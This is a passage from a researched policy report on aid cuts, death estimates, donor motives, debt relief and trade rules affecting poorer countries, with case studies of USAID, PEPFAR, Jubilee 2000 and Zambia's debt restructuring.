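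Donors are cutting health aid more than aid to any other sector, by somewhere between 29% and 46% from 2024 to 2026. About 60% of Malawi's health spending comes from abroad, and the OECD expects direct health aid to the country to halve over those two years. The sector figures are rough because the OECD applied each donor's 2024 spending pattern to its new aid total.

### How the United States could stop so quickly

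On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order pausing new development aid for 90 days. The State Department extended the pause to most humanitarian aid, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which managed most American aid, told the organisations working for it to stop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Assistance Review*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio then allowed some programmes to restart, though not reliably, and on 10 March announced the end of 83% of USAID's programmes. The State Department took over the rest, and by July USAID had effectively ceased to exist.

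The administration could do this because American aid reaches people through thousands of separate contracts and grants, which officials can cancel. Stopping payment alone did much of the damage, because a clinic that can't pay its nurses will close even if a court later rules in its favor. The Congressional Research Service reports that the government let some projects resume without paying their invoices on time, despite court orders, and that some contractors reportedly faced bankruptcy.

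Congress had already approved the money, and the US Constitution gives it control of spending. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president can ask Congress to cancel funds and can withhold them for 45 days while Congress decides. If Congress does not agree, the president must spend the money, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Rescission Proposal Builds on Illegal Impoundments, Would Undermine Future Funding Deals* explains. In July 2025, Congress agreed to cancel about $8 billion of foreign aid.

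The administration then found a way to cancel funds without Congress's agreement. On 28 August the White House asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion. Most of the remaining funds were due to expire on 30 September, the end of the budget year, before the 45 days Congress had to consider the request would run out. Budget lawyers call this a pocket rescission, and the Center for Global Development's *The Pocket Rescission Gambit* predicted a fight over Congress's power of the purse.

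Aid groups sued, but on 26 September the Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep withholding $4 billion while the case continued, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposed the decision. The majority thought the 1974 law probably barred private groups from bringing such a suit. The order was provisional, but the money expired four days later.

So even an act of Congress gave the recipients nothing they could enforce. The people suing were American charities and contractors.

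Spending fell less than the announcement suggested. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, found that USAID's spending in the budget year to September 2025 was 23% lower than the year before, and its new commitments were 43% lower. Part of the gap exists because that budget year began before Trump took office. Officials also reversed some cancellations under pressure from Congress, and closing a contract early costs money. Domestic politics could therefore slow and soften the cuts, though it did not prevent them.

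### Counting the deaths

Rubio and Elon Musk, who led the effort to shut USAID, have both said that no deaths have been linked to the cuts. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) reports on three families who disagree. One lost a ten-year-old boy in Nigeria to an asthma attack. Cases like these can't show how many people died, and estimates of the total differ enormously.

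The most quoted estimate of the effect of cutting USAID funding is 14 million additional deaths by 2030. It comes from *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2025). The study sorted funding in 133 countries into four levels, from under $2 per person a year to more than $7, and compared death rates from 2001 to 2021. After adjusting for income, sanitation, doctors and similar factors, it found death rates 15% lower where funding was high, which implied that USAID had prevented almost 92 million deaths. The 14 million figure is a projection that assumes 83% of the funding was cut in 2025 and the rest could follow.

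The statistician Aaron Brown disputes these numbers in Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026). Brown calculates that about 160 million more people would have died over the period if death rates at each age had stayed at their 2001 level. For these numbers to be right, USAID, with around a sixth of the world's aid, would have to account for well over half of that improvement, more than economic growth, other donors and poorer countries' own efforts combined. Brown's other objection, that the study merely correlates two trends, is too harsh, because the study compared countries with different levels of funding and used deaths from injuries as a check. But it recorded income and the other factors only as above or below the median, so its estimate of USAID's effect could easily include progress that had other causes.

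A later study by largely the same group projected that cuts by all donors would cause 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 on current trends and 22.6 million if the cuts became severe, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*. Brown points out that cutting every donor's aid can hardly cause fewer deaths than cutting one agency's. The first study's projection was higher than 9.4 million partly because it accepted Rubio's 83% figure. One of the researchers, Davide Rasella, told Devex that the real reduction now appeared to be less than 40%.

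The Center for Global Development (2025) worked from the bottom up:

Lives lost = lives saved per dollar of aid × dollars cut

The estimate assumed that American health aid had been saving one life for every $3,457, and humanitarian aid one for every $17,837. A $3.1 billion cut in health spending would then lead to about 900,000 deaths. The estimated total for the 2025 budget year was between 500,000 and 1 million deaths, depending on whether spending was compared with 2023 or 2024. The method treats every dollar as equally effective, so it overstates the deaths if officials protected the most effective programmes.

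In early 2025, as many as 3.7 million people may have lost HIV treatment paid for by the United States, but by September coverage had broadly recovered. After seeing the full spending data, researchers at one think tank concluded that deaths in that budget year were probably much lower than they had forecast, except perhaps in wars and famines. They still worry about later years, because HIV programmes had maintained drug supplies by testing fewer people and cutting staff by 22%.

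Brooke Nichols of Boston University keeps a running tally of projected deaths, which, according to Brown, stood at 781,343 for the first year. Brown respects this and the think tank's method more than the *Lancet* study, but also cites Egypt, where fewer people died in May 2025 than in May 2024. Egypt is a poor test because USAID's spending there fell by only 12% in that budget year and, at under $2 per Egyptian, had been too low for the country to count as exposed in the *Lancet* study.

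Nobody has good death records for the places where the cuts were probably most lethal, such as South Sudan and Somalia. It is plausible that the cuts caused several hundred thousand deaths in the first year, but the number could also be much lower. Some people must have died, given how many lost food, medicine or care.

### Whose interests aid serves

Donors have never allocated aid by poverty alone. In 2025, Ukraine received $44.9 billion from OECD donors, including EU institutions, while all the least developed countries (LDCs) together received $28.1 billion. Ukraine has fewer than 40 million people, and the LDCs have more than a billion.

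But $20.4 billion of Ukraine's money was an EU loan that the OECD values as a gift of $2.4 billion. At that value, Ukraine's total drops to about $27 billion, slightly less than the LDCs got, though Ukraine still received many times more per person. Europeans had obvious security reasons to help a neighbour resist invasion, as well as sympathy for its people, and the figures don't show how much of the aid was due to each.

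Some aid never leaves the donor country. Donors may count as aid the cost of housing and feeding refugees at home during their first year, which came to $23.0 billion in 2025, or 13% of all aid. That is almost as much as the $23.5 billion they gave directly to the least developed countries. CONCORD, a confederation of European aid charities, argues that such spending inflates the totals, and MiGAZIN's *AidWatch* (2026) reports that CONCORD singles out Germany. Sheltering refugees helps people in great need, often from poor countries, but it doesn't help the budgets of the countries they left.

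In *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (2000), Alberto Alesina and David Dollar compared the aid that countries received with their poverty, policies and political ties. They found that colonial history and voting with the donor at the UN explained who received aid about as well as poverty or good government did. France favoured its former colonies, Japan favoured countries that voted with it, and the United States gave very large sums to Egypt and Israel. A badly run former colony could get more than an equally poor but better governed country without such ties. The Nordic countries, by contrast, gave more to poorer and more democratic countries.

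Correlations like these are open to doubt, since a former colony may get more aid because the donor knows it better. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker used a cleaner test in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006). Ten of the UN Security Council's fifteen seats are non-permanent and rotate among countries in two-year terms. Taking a seat makes a country's vote more valuable without making the country needier. Kuziemko and Werker found that American aid rose by 59% while a country sat on the council and fell back soon after it left. The increase was largest in years when the council had important business, and the whole pattern is hard to explain except as payment for votes.

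The sums were tens of millions of dollars per country, so buying votes can't explain the whole aid budget. But the study does show how quickly aid rises when a donor gains an interest in a country and falls when that interest ends. The same seems to have happened on a larger scale after the Soviet Union collapsed. Aid fell every year from 1992 to 1995, the only time before now that the OECD has recorded three straight years of decline.

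### Where donors were generous

The best example of goodwill is PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief. In January 2003, when HIV was killing over two million people a year and very few Africans could get treatment, President George W. Bush proposed spending $15 billion over five years. Congress approved the plan with large majorities from both parties. The law created a coordinator in the State Department with authority over all the agencies involved, and the programme had numerical goals from the start, including treatment for two million people. It first focused on fifteen badly affected countries, mostly in Africa. American agencies paid local clinics, charities and governments to test people and supply drugs, which were soon mostly cheap generics. The agencies also collected detailed data on the results.

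PEPFAR has cost more than $100 billion. The US government estimates that it has saved about 25 million lives, which works out at around $4,000 each, close to the $3,883 per life that the Center for Global Development uses for HIV aid. Independent evidence also points to a large effect. In *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (2012), Eran Bendavid and colleagues compared nine of PEPFAR's original countries with eighteen other African countries. They found that an adult's odds of dying fell by 16% more in the PEPFAR countries, and estimated that this prevented about 740,000 deaths between 2004 and 2008.

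Strategic interest explains little of this, since Zambia and Malawi could offer the United States almost nothing in return. PEPFAR lasted through four presidents and had defenders in both parties, including many evangelical Christians. In 2025, when the White House asked Congress to cancel $400 million of HIV funding, senators from the president's party had the cut removed from the bill. But PEPFAR was still a goodwill transfer, and nothing in its design kept the clinics open when the United States paused foreign aid in January 2025.

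Aid has also held up well during economic crises. The OECD reports that it grew by 38% across the oil shocks of the 1970s and by 20% during the debt crises of the 1980s. It kept rising through the 2008 financial crisis, dipping only in 2011 and 2012, and rose by 15% in two years during the pandemic.

That is good evidence that donors sometimes help even when it costs them something. It is weaker evidence that donors give more as they get richer, because the two big declines in aid, in the 1990s and since 2024, came while their economies were growing. Politics seems to have mattered more than what donors could afford.

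Four donors still exceed the 0.7% target. In 2025 Norway gave 1.03% of its national income, Luxembourg 0.99%, Sweden 0.85% and Denmark 0.72%, and all four gave more than the year before. Sweden has been above 0.7% for about half a century, through several recessions and under both left-wing and right-wing governments. None of the four has a formal empire to maintain in Africa or needs votes the way a superpower does.

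These four countries show that democracies can keep up generous aid for a long time. If every OECD donor had given 0.7% of its national income in 2025, aid would have been about $470 billion, well above the $318 billion a year that Levitt gives as the cost of nearly ending extreme poverty with cash. But all four are small economies, and poorer countries can't choose their donors. The prospects for voluntary sharing of AI's gains would be much better if AI's owners were mostly in countries like Norway.

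### The $100 billion climate promise

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. Like the 0.7% target, this was a collective promise, but it was vaguer in that it gave no country a share. So when the total fell short, every government could blame the others.

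Rich countries missed their goal of mobilizing $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, which counted the money for donors, recorded $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. The total first passed $100 billion in 2022, two years late, when it reached $115.9 billion.

Because the promise was to "mobilise" money, governments could count their own grants and loans, their share of lending by development banks, export credits, and private investment that public money had helped to attract. They counted loans at face value, although borrowers have to repay them, and loans made up more than two-thirds of the public finance in 2022. The charity Oxfam counted only the gift portion of loans and the part of each project that was really about climate, and estimated the true value for that year at $28 billion to $35 billion. Donors also included much of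 the money in their aid figures, so the two promises overlapped, although the original climate promise was for "new and additional" resources.

The promise still achieved something. Climate finance roughly doubled between 2013 and 2022, and campaigners could hold governments to a public figure with a deadline. Its successor, agreed in Baku in November 2024, is at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". Like the first, it sets no national shares and counts money from many sources. A wider goal of $1.3 trillion a year includes private investment. India's delegate rejected the deal as an illusion minutes after its adoption, and two months later President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement.

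### Is aid the wrong instrument?

Some economists who care deeply about global poverty think rich countries should worry less about how much they give. Lant Pritchett, a development economist, told Mounk that development means transforming the whole country: a productive economy, a capable state, a government that answers to citizens, and equal treatment under the law. No donor can supply this from outside. In Pritchett's view, aid agencies have drifted into charity work, which is worthwhile and relieves the worst effects of poverty but doesn't end it. He thinks the greatest loss is of ideas, because brilliant people spend their careers testing small interventions instead of working out how states become competent and economies grow.

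The historical record mostly supports Pritchett on this point. China and Vietnam escaped mass poverty through growth, and aid played a minor part. Pritchett also notes that Ethiopia's government spends around $300 per person a year in total, and that only a bigger economy can raise that figure very far.

Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on consumption and poverty, goes further and argues in *The Great Escape* (2013) that aid can weaken the states it is meant to help. A government that depends on aid has to please donors instead of keeping its taxpayers reasonably content. In a later essay, *Do we need to rethink the Robin Hood principle?*, Deaton adds a moral doubt. He argues that citizens of one country have something like a mutual insurance contract, with duties to each other that they don't have to foreigners, and that elites who forget this lose the trust of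 people at home. A voter who agrees may oppose aid on principle, without being selfish or indifferent, and might still oppose it if their country became much richer.

The strongest evidence for foreign aid comes from health. Vaccines bought with foreign money protect children whether or not the state becomes more capable, and Deaton accepts that health campaigns paid for by aid have saved millions of lives. In Malawi, people who would have died in 2006 are alive because of PEPFAR, although it did not make the country rich. Pritchett would call that mitigation, and would probably agree that it was worth the money.

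Still, the events of 2025 partly support Deaton's worry about the state. After the United States suspended its health programmes, Nigeria's lawmakers quickly approved an extra $200 million for health. The health minister, Mohammed Pate, said that responsibility for Nigerians' health care "ultimately rests on us". Nigeria could evidently have spent more earlier. But American health aid to the country may have fallen by about $500 million, in which case the extra money would have covered less than half of the loss. Few countries as poor as Nigeria replaced even that share of the aid they lost.

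Cash transfers address a different part of the objection, because they bypass the agencies and the government. In western Kenya, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households, in villages chosen at random. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger et al., 2022) found that each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50, since recipients spent the money at their neighbours' shops and farms. A 2025 follow-up found that infant deaths had fallen by almost half, with the largest effect where the money arrived around the time of a birth and a clinic with a doctor was nearby.

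These trials don't refute Pritchett, because no one has shown that a one-off payment turns a poor region into a prosperous one. But his case for putting growth first depends on poorer countries still being able to grow as China and Vietnam did. If cheap robots prevented that, many people might need relief for decades. Deaton's concern would then become more serious, since a government that got most of its income from abroad would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Sending the money directly to households would avoid some of that problem but leave them dependent on the foreign government that sent it.

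## Debt relief

Creditors can also help a poorer country by cancelling its debts. A creditor that has signed away a debt can't ask for the money again, whereas a donor can stop a grant later, as the United States did in 2025. Debt relief can therefore last even when it is given purely out of goodwill.

### Why creditors wait for each other

Governments in poorer countries borrow from other governments, from private banks and bondholders, and from multilateral lenders such as the World Bank and the IMF, which many governments own jointly. In 2024, multilateral lenders held 34.6% of the long-term foreign debt of governments in low- and middle-income countries, other governments held 12.1%, and private lenders held the rest, according to the World Bank's *International Debt Report 2025*.

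If a company can't pay its debts, a court can stop creditors from seizing its assets, decide how much each gets and force a reluctant minority to accept. No court can do this for a country. In 2001 Anne Krueger, then the IMF's second-in-command, proposed a similar procedure for governments, but the United States opposed it and the IMF dropped the idea in 2003. A country in trouble therefore has to negotiate with its creditors, each of whom would like the others to take the losses.

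Suppose a country owes $50 to each of two creditors and can pay only $60 in total. If each forgives $20, each gets $30. If one forgives $40 and the other forgives nothing, the first gets $10 and the second gets its full $50. Each creditor therefore gains by waiting for the other to go first. While they wait, the country can hardly borrow, its economy suffers, and there may be less than $60 left to share.

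Many newer bonds contain a collective action clause, which lets a large majority of bondholders impose a deal on the rest. The clause helps with stubborn bondholders but can't settle a dispute between bondholders and governments.

### From Mexico's default to HIPC

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could no longer pay its foreign debts. American interest rates had risen steeply and export prices had fallen, so dozens of other countries were soon in the same position. Creditors at first treated this as a temporary shortage of cash, postponing payments and lending more. In 1989, under a plan named after the US Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady, Western banks finally started to accept large losses on their loans, mostly to middle-income countries in Latin America.

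The poorest countries owed most of their debt to governments and multilateral lenders. The Paris Club, an informal group of mostly Western creditor governments, began cancelling part of it in 1988, starting with up to a third of the payments it was rescheduling and reaching two-thirds by 1994. The multilateral lenders expected full repayment until 1996, when the IMF and the World Bank launched the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) Initiative, the first scheme to cover their own loans. *Understanding the Heavily Indebted Poor Country Initiative (HIPC)*, by the campaign group Jubilee USA, describes the creditors as "forced to acknowledge the seriousness of the debt crisis".

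To qualify, a country had to be poor enough to rely on the World Bank's soft loans, follow an IMF reform programme and have more debt than it could carry even after the Paris Club's usual relief. The creditors first set that limit at 200% to 250% of a year's exports. In 1999 they lowered it to 150%, which let in more countries and gave each more relief. A separate test compared debt with government revenue in countries that traded heavily.

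The limit also determined the size of the cut. If a country exported $1 billion a year and its debts were worth $2.5 billion after the usual relief, $1 billion of that debt, or 40%, was over the limit. Every creditor was then asked to reduce its claim by 40%. This largely solved the waiting problem among official lenders, who had agreed in advance to share the loss, but nobody could force private creditors to take the same cut.

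Relief came in two steps. At the *decision point*, the IMF and the World Bank agreed that a country qualified, and some creditors reduced the payments due. The country then had to stay on its IMF programme, follow a written plan for reducing poverty for at least a year, and carry out a list of reforms. Zambia's list included steps towards selling its biggest state-owned bank. At the *completion point*, the creditors cancelled the debt irrevocably. Jubilee USA reports that some people called the process an obstacle course.

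The Multilateral Debt Relief Initiative (MDRI) followed in 2005, after leaders of the G8 group of large economies agreed to it at Gleneagles, Scotland. For countries that completed HIPC, it cancelled all eligible debts to the IMF, the World Bank and the African Development Fund, according to the IMF's *Debt Relief Under the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries Initiative* (2023).

By September 2003 creditors had approved debt relief packages for 27 countries worth $51 billion over time, according to the IMF (2003). By the World Bank's count, the two schemes have now relieved 37 countries, 31 of them in Africa, of more than $100 billion in debt. Somalia, the most recent, reached its completion point in December 2023, 27 years after the launch.

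### Jubilee 2000

A public campaign, Jubilee 2000, deserves much of the credit for the more generous terms. Martin Dent, a British university lecturer, and Bill Peters, a retired diplomat, took the idea from the biblical jubilee, a year in which creditors forgave debts, and called for mass cancellation by 2000. In May 1998 about 70,000 people formed a human chain around the centre of Birmingham while G8 leaders met in the city. The campaign spread to dozens of countries and collected some 24 million signatures.

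Creditor governments agreed to widen HIPC at their summit in Cologne in June 1999. Within months, the United States and Britain had promised to cancel all the debts that qualifying countries owed them directly. President Clinton still needed money from Congress, where Jesse Helms, the conservative chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had long attacked foreign aid. The singer Bono and several religious leaders won him over with arguments from the Bible, and Congress approved $435 million in 2000. Joshua Busby argues in *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry* (2007) that this approach worked because only a few politicians could block relief, and campaigners appealed to values those politicians already held.

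Jubilee 2000 is the strongest case of public pressure producing a large transfer to poorer countries. Millions of people in rich countries campaigned for Malawi and Mozambique even though these countries had almost nothing to offer in return. This is strong evidence that many voters care about strangers.

Debt relief was also slow, with almost 23 years passing between Mexico's announcement of its default in August 1982 and the G8 summit at Gleneagles in July 2005. The relief cost creditors less than it seemed to, because much of the debt would never have been repaid by countries in such trouble. Daniel Cohen argued in *The HIPC Initiative: True and False Promises* (2001) that the relief was far less generous once its value was adjusted for the risk of non-payment. Giving up doubtful claims was easier for governments than handing over the same amount in cash would have been.

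### What the relief paid for

*Funding Agenda 2030 and an SDG Stimulus* (Martin, 2026), a report to the UN Secretary-General, says creditors aimed to reduce a country's debt payments to 10% of government revenue. Martin runs Development Finance International, a non-profit group that has long worked for debtor governments. The report estimates that the savings let countries raise social spending by an average of 3% of GDP for over a decade. Uganda, the first country to complete the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) initiative, put its savings into a Poverty Action Fund that paid for primary schools, clinics and rural roads.

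Debt relief was probably only one cause of the extra spending. Aid was also rising in those years, and high commodity prices helped many African budgets. The schemes also offset some of the gain. Under the MDRI, the World Bank cut each country's new funding by the amount of the payments the Bank had forgiven, then distributed donor money among poor countries according to its ratings of their policies. A country with a low rating could end up with little extra cash.

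Some economists expected the debts to build up again. William Easterly found in *How Did Heavily Indebted Poor Countries Become Heavily Indebted?* (2002) that governments had responded to two decades of earlier relief by borrowing more. Several HIPC countries did get into debt trouble again, though low interest rates, eager lenders and the pandemic also contributed to the later borrowing.

Cancelling a debt also helps only once, and a country whose factories had closed would need money every year. Cancellation does little for a poor country that has borrowed little.

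### Creditors who sued

Because HIPC couldn't bind private creditors, some investors, which critics called vulture funds, bought old debts cheaply and sued for much more. When they won, money that other creditors had given up went to investors that had refused to give up their share. In 1999 a company called Donegal International paid about $3.3 million for a debt that Zambia owed Romania for tractors and other goods. It later sued for about $55 million, and in 2007 the High Court in London awarded it roughly $15 million. In 2009 the same court ordered Liberia, which was recovering from civil war, to pay two investment funds about $20 million on a loan from the 1970s.

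Parliament responded with the Debt Relief (Developing Countries) Act 2010. Under the Act, a creditor using British courts to collect on the old debts of HIPC countries can recover only what it would have received by joining in the relief. The Act also covers foreign judgments that a creditor tries to enforce in Britain. Parliament passed it for one year and made it permanent in 2011. Liberia's two creditors settled in 2010 for a small fraction of their claim.

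Before the Act, debtors had to rely on every creditor's restraint. Now a judge has to apply the limit, whoever owns the debt and whichever party is in power. The Act is therefore much stronger than Britain's aid target law, but it was easier to pass because the cost fell on a few unpopular investors and the Treasury lost nothing. It applies only to debts from before the Act, so it couldn't help with the bonds that Zambia sold from 2012.

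### Zambia's second debt crisis

Creditors wrote off most of Zambia's public debt in 2005. The government then borrowed again to build roads, railways and dams, with much of the money coming from Chinese state-owned banks. *Zambia*, a case study by Grigorian and Bhayana (2024) for the Center for Global Development, describes how China at first refused to disclose its claims and stopped Zambia from showing the loan terms to other lenders.

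When the pandemic hit, Zambia's copper earnings fell and its currency lost much of its value. In June 2020 it asked to suspend its debt payments, and creditor governments postponed $23 million of them. In the autumn it asked bondholders to wait until April 2021 for their interest. A committee of 14 American and European financial firms, holding about 40% of the bonds, refused. By the end of the year public debt had reached 104% of GDP.

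Zambia applied for relief under the Common Framework, which the G20 group of large economies had just created. Its main purpose was to get China, by then the biggest government lender to many poor countries, to negotiate alongside the Paris Club. A country that gets relief from these governments must seek terms at least as good from its other creditors, a rule known as comparability of treatment. The main stages were:

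| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | Zambia misses a bond payment and defaults |
| February 2021 | It applies to the Common Framework |
| December 2021 | IMF staff agree a loan programme with the government |
| June 2022 | Creditor governments form a committee, with China and France in the chair |
| July 2022 | The committee promises enough relief to make the debt sustainable |
| August 2022 | The IMF approves a loan of about $1.3 billion |
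| June 2023 | The committee agrees the main terms |
| October 2023 | Zambia and the committee agree a detailed memorandum |
| November 2023 | The committee rejects the bondholders' proposed deal |
| March 2024 | Bondholders and the government agree new terms |
| June 2024 | Zambia swaps the old bonds for new ones |

The first delay did a lot of damage because the IMF won't normally lend to a country with unsustainable debts until creditors promise relief. Zambia's creditor governments took 16 months just to form a committee. Zambia owed China about $4.1 billion of its $6.3 billion debt to other governments, so relief depended largely on China's agreement. For a time, China also argued that multilateral lenders should share the losses.

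The creditors then disagreed about which loans counted as official. They eventually reclassified $1.7 billion of Chinese loans as commercial, which took them out of the governments' deal and left Zambia to negotiate them separately. Grigorian and Bhayana consider this the most important procedural innovation in the case, because later restructurings could use the same division.

The official creditors lowered the interest rate and gave Zambia until 2043 to repay, according to the Paris Club's *Debt treatment* page. They cancelled none of the principal, but easier terms can still greatly reduce the value of a debt. If money could otherwise earn 5% a year, a $100 loan that pays 1% interest and falls due in 20 years is worth only about $50 today. Zambia's debt falls due in stages, so its value fell by less than that.

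Under the deal, Zambia would have to pay higher interest from 2026 and finish repaying by 2038 if the IMF and World Bank's measure of its capacity to carry debt improved enough by the end of its IMF programme. Creditors, whose delays had held back Zambia's recovery, would then share in it.

SABC News' *Zambia announces debt restructuring agreement with bondholders* reported that the first deal would cut the face value of bondholders' claims by 18%. The official committee rejected a version of that deal as too favourable to bondholders, who then accepted a larger cut. In the final deal, they gave up about $840 million, or 22%, of the $3.9 billion they were owed, including unpaid interest. Counting the later payment dates and other terms, the reduction in present value was about 40%, according to Diamond TV Zambia's *Zambia’s Debt Burden Eases After 2024 Restructuring*. Comparability of treatment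 therefore got Zambia a better deal, but reaching it took several more months.

Multilateral lenders accepted no reduction in the debt Zambia owed them, unlike under HIPC. They argue that their protected status lets them keep lending cheaply when others stop. They did provide new money to Zambia. The World Bank began giving grants in 2023, and the IMF lent a total of about $1.7 billion before the programme ended in January 2026 (IMF 2026).

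William Roos, the French official who co-chaired the creditor committee, admitted that the process had been "painful for Zambia", according to The News' *Zambia’s debt restructuring becomes painful test case*. After the bond swap, Zambia still had to sign a separate agreement with each creditor government. China signed in April 2025, Britain in November 2025 and Israel in May 2026. The Paris Club still lists six agreements as ongoing, including those with the United States, Sweden and Denmark. Zambia owes some of these governments very little, so paperwork may explain the delay, but it is odd that Sweden and Denmark, two of the world's most generous aid donors, are among the last to sign.

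### The terms West Germany got

Creditors have been much more generous than this. In London in February 1953, creditors from some twenty countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Greece and Pakistan, agreed to cut West Germany's foreign debts from before and after the war from roughly 30 billion marks to 15 billion. West Germany got about thirty years to pay most of the rest, and for the first five years it mainly paid interest.

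The negotiators meant the payments to come out of West Germany's trade surplus, so creditors who wanted their money had a reason to buy German goods. If the country ran into difficulty, it could ask for new talks. In practice the payments took less than about 5% of its export earnings. By comparison, the governments of poorer countries that are short of cash today but can still sell bonds abroad will typically spend 17% to 18% of export earnings on debt in the coming years, according to Diwan, London and Morgan (2026), in *Emerging debt challenges for developing countries*.

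West Germany's debt terms also protected it if exports were weak, whereas Zambia's raise its payments if the economy does well. Martin finds that clauses in the recent deals for Chad, Sri Lanka and Suriname speed up repayment when exports grow, in some cases enough to cancel out the relief.

Creditors cancelled half of West Germany's debt for political reasons, not because the country was poor. The debt was only about a fifth of its yearly output, and the economy was already growing fast. The Cold War had begun, there was fighting in Korea, and the United States wanted a prosperous West Germany that could help defend Europe. It gave up more than 60% of its claims for post-war aid, which also made it easier for West Germany to pay private bondholders, many of them American or British. The negotiators also remembered how badly the reparations after the First World War had turned out.

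The agreement seems to have benefited both West Germany and its creditors. Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues found in *The Economic Consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement* (2019) that it helped West Germany grow by freeing money for public investment and lowering borrowing costs. The creditors got a strong ally, a large export market and most of the payments they had agreed to. These benefits gave them good reasons to be generous to West Germany, and they would have had far weaker reasons to be generous to Zambia.

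### Paying out more than comes in

Low- and middle-income countries paid $1.4 trillion in interest and principal on their foreign debts in 2025, the fifth consecutive annual increase, according to the World Bank's *Developing Countries’ External Debt Surges to Record $9.4 Trillion* (2026). The total includes payments on companies' debts as well as governments'. Between 2022 and 2025 these countries paid creditors $436 billion more than they received in new loans, but long-term debt went from a net outflow of $118 billion in 2024 to a net inflow of $45 billion in 2025.

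In 2025, countries poor enough to qualify for the World Bank's soft loans agreed to pay private lenders an average of 8.2% interest on new borrowing, the highest rate since 1989.

Governments in developing countries spent $995 billion on net interest in 2025, according to *A world of debt* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. It finds that 3.7 billion people live in the 51 countries where the government spends more on interest than on health or education. Much of this interest stays in the country, because governments also borrow from their own banks and pension funds. Martin estimates that about 60% of all debt payments by the global South go to holders of domestic debt. Cutting foreign debt would not reduce those payments, and cutting domestic debt could bankrupt local banks.

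The countries with the least access to credit are in the worst position. Low- and lower-middle-income countries as a group received $27 billion more from foreign lenders in 2024 than they paid back, according to Diwan and colleagues. But twelve of them, which were short of cash and had not recently sold bonds abroad, paid out $16 billion more than they received.

In the wider group, 46 countries paid private creditors more than they got from them, and 50 of 76 did the same with China. China had lent heavily in the 2010s and was now collecting repayments while making fewer new loans.

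Multilateral lenders have been filling part of the gap, but their money often ends up with private and Chinese creditors, a problem Diwan and colleagues call leakage. A soft loan meant for a power station may in effect repay a bondholder in London, while the country still owes the World Bank. Some of the same governments are now losing grants as donors cut aid, which leaves them even less to spend after paying creditors.

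## Trade rules

Rich countries also affect poorer ones through rules on what those countries can export, and the export earnings can be much larger than aid. According to the IMF's *Kingdom of Lesotho 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), exports to the United States were worth about 10% of Lesotho's GDP, while aid that USAID funded or managed came to about 2%. Some of the export money pays for imported cloth, so the comparison slightly overstates what Lesotho gains from trade.

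### How income moves without a payment

Suppose a factory in Lesotho sells jeans to an American importer for $10 a pair, and the United States puts a 15% tariff on them. The importer owes the US Treasury $1.50 a pair. It can charge shoppers more, pay the factory less, or buy from a country whose jeans face a lower tariff. In the last two cases, people in Lesotho lose income even though their government pays nothing.

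If a government subsidises its farmers to grow more cotton than they otherwise would, the extra supply lowers the world price, and a farmer in Mali earns less from the same harvest. Buyers gain from lower prices, so grain subsidies hurt farmers in Argentina but help families in countries that import grain.

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to sell a product in a country for a limited time, which lets the inventor charge more. If the inventor is foreign, the extra money leaves the country. Hémous, Lepot and colleagues (2026), in *Trade, Innovation and Optimal Patent Protection*, point out that everybody benefits from the research that patents encourage, but only customers in the country that grants the patent pay the higher price. Every government therefore has a reason to offer weak protection and let others pay for the research.

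### Bargaining and enforcement

Most of the rules come from the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced an older agreement, the GATT, in 1995. Each member promises not to raise its tariffs above certain limits, and generally has to offer the same tariff to all other members. Decisions need consensus, so in theory Chad can block a deal as easily as the United States can.

In practice, a country's bargaining power depends mostly on how much it imports, because access to its market is the main thing it can offer. *The Uruguay Round North–South Grand Bargain* (Ostry, 2009) says that before the 1980s, poorer countries mainly asked for access without offering any in return. They could still benefit when large economies cut tariffs for each other, but those cuts were mostly on goods that rich countries wanted to sell.

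If a government breaks its promises, another member can complain, and a panel of experts hears the case. A government that loses has to change its policy, but it pays no fine or compensation for past losses. If it refuses to change the policy, the winner can get permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods enough to do about as much damage as the violation. Since December 2019, a loser has been able to stall a case by appealing, because the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges.

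Retaliation does little to help a small economy in a trade dispute with a large one. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. Higher tariffs on American goods would have raised prices in Antigua and hardly affected American exporters. In 2007 the arbitrators therefore allowed it to suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property instead, up to $21 million a year. Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion. More than ten years later, it had neither used the permission nor reached a settlement.

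### The Uruguay Round bargain

The WTO grew out of the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations, which ran from 1986 to 1994. Bernhardt explains in *North-South Trade Imbalances* that textiles and farm goods had long been largely exempt from trade talks, and that poorer countries hoped finally to sell more of both to rich ones. In return, they opened some of their service industries to foreign companies and accepted TRIPS, an agreement on intellectual property. TRIPS requires countries to offer patents in all fields of technology, lasting 20 years from the date of application.

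| What changed | Who gave it | When |
|---|---|---|
| End of textile quotas | Rich countries | 16% of trade in 1995, 17% in 1998, 18% in 2002, the last 49% in 2005 |
| Farm tariffs cut by an average of 36% | Rich countries | 1995 to 2000 |
| Patents and other protection under TRIPS | Developing countries | 2000, or 2005 for products they had not previously patented |
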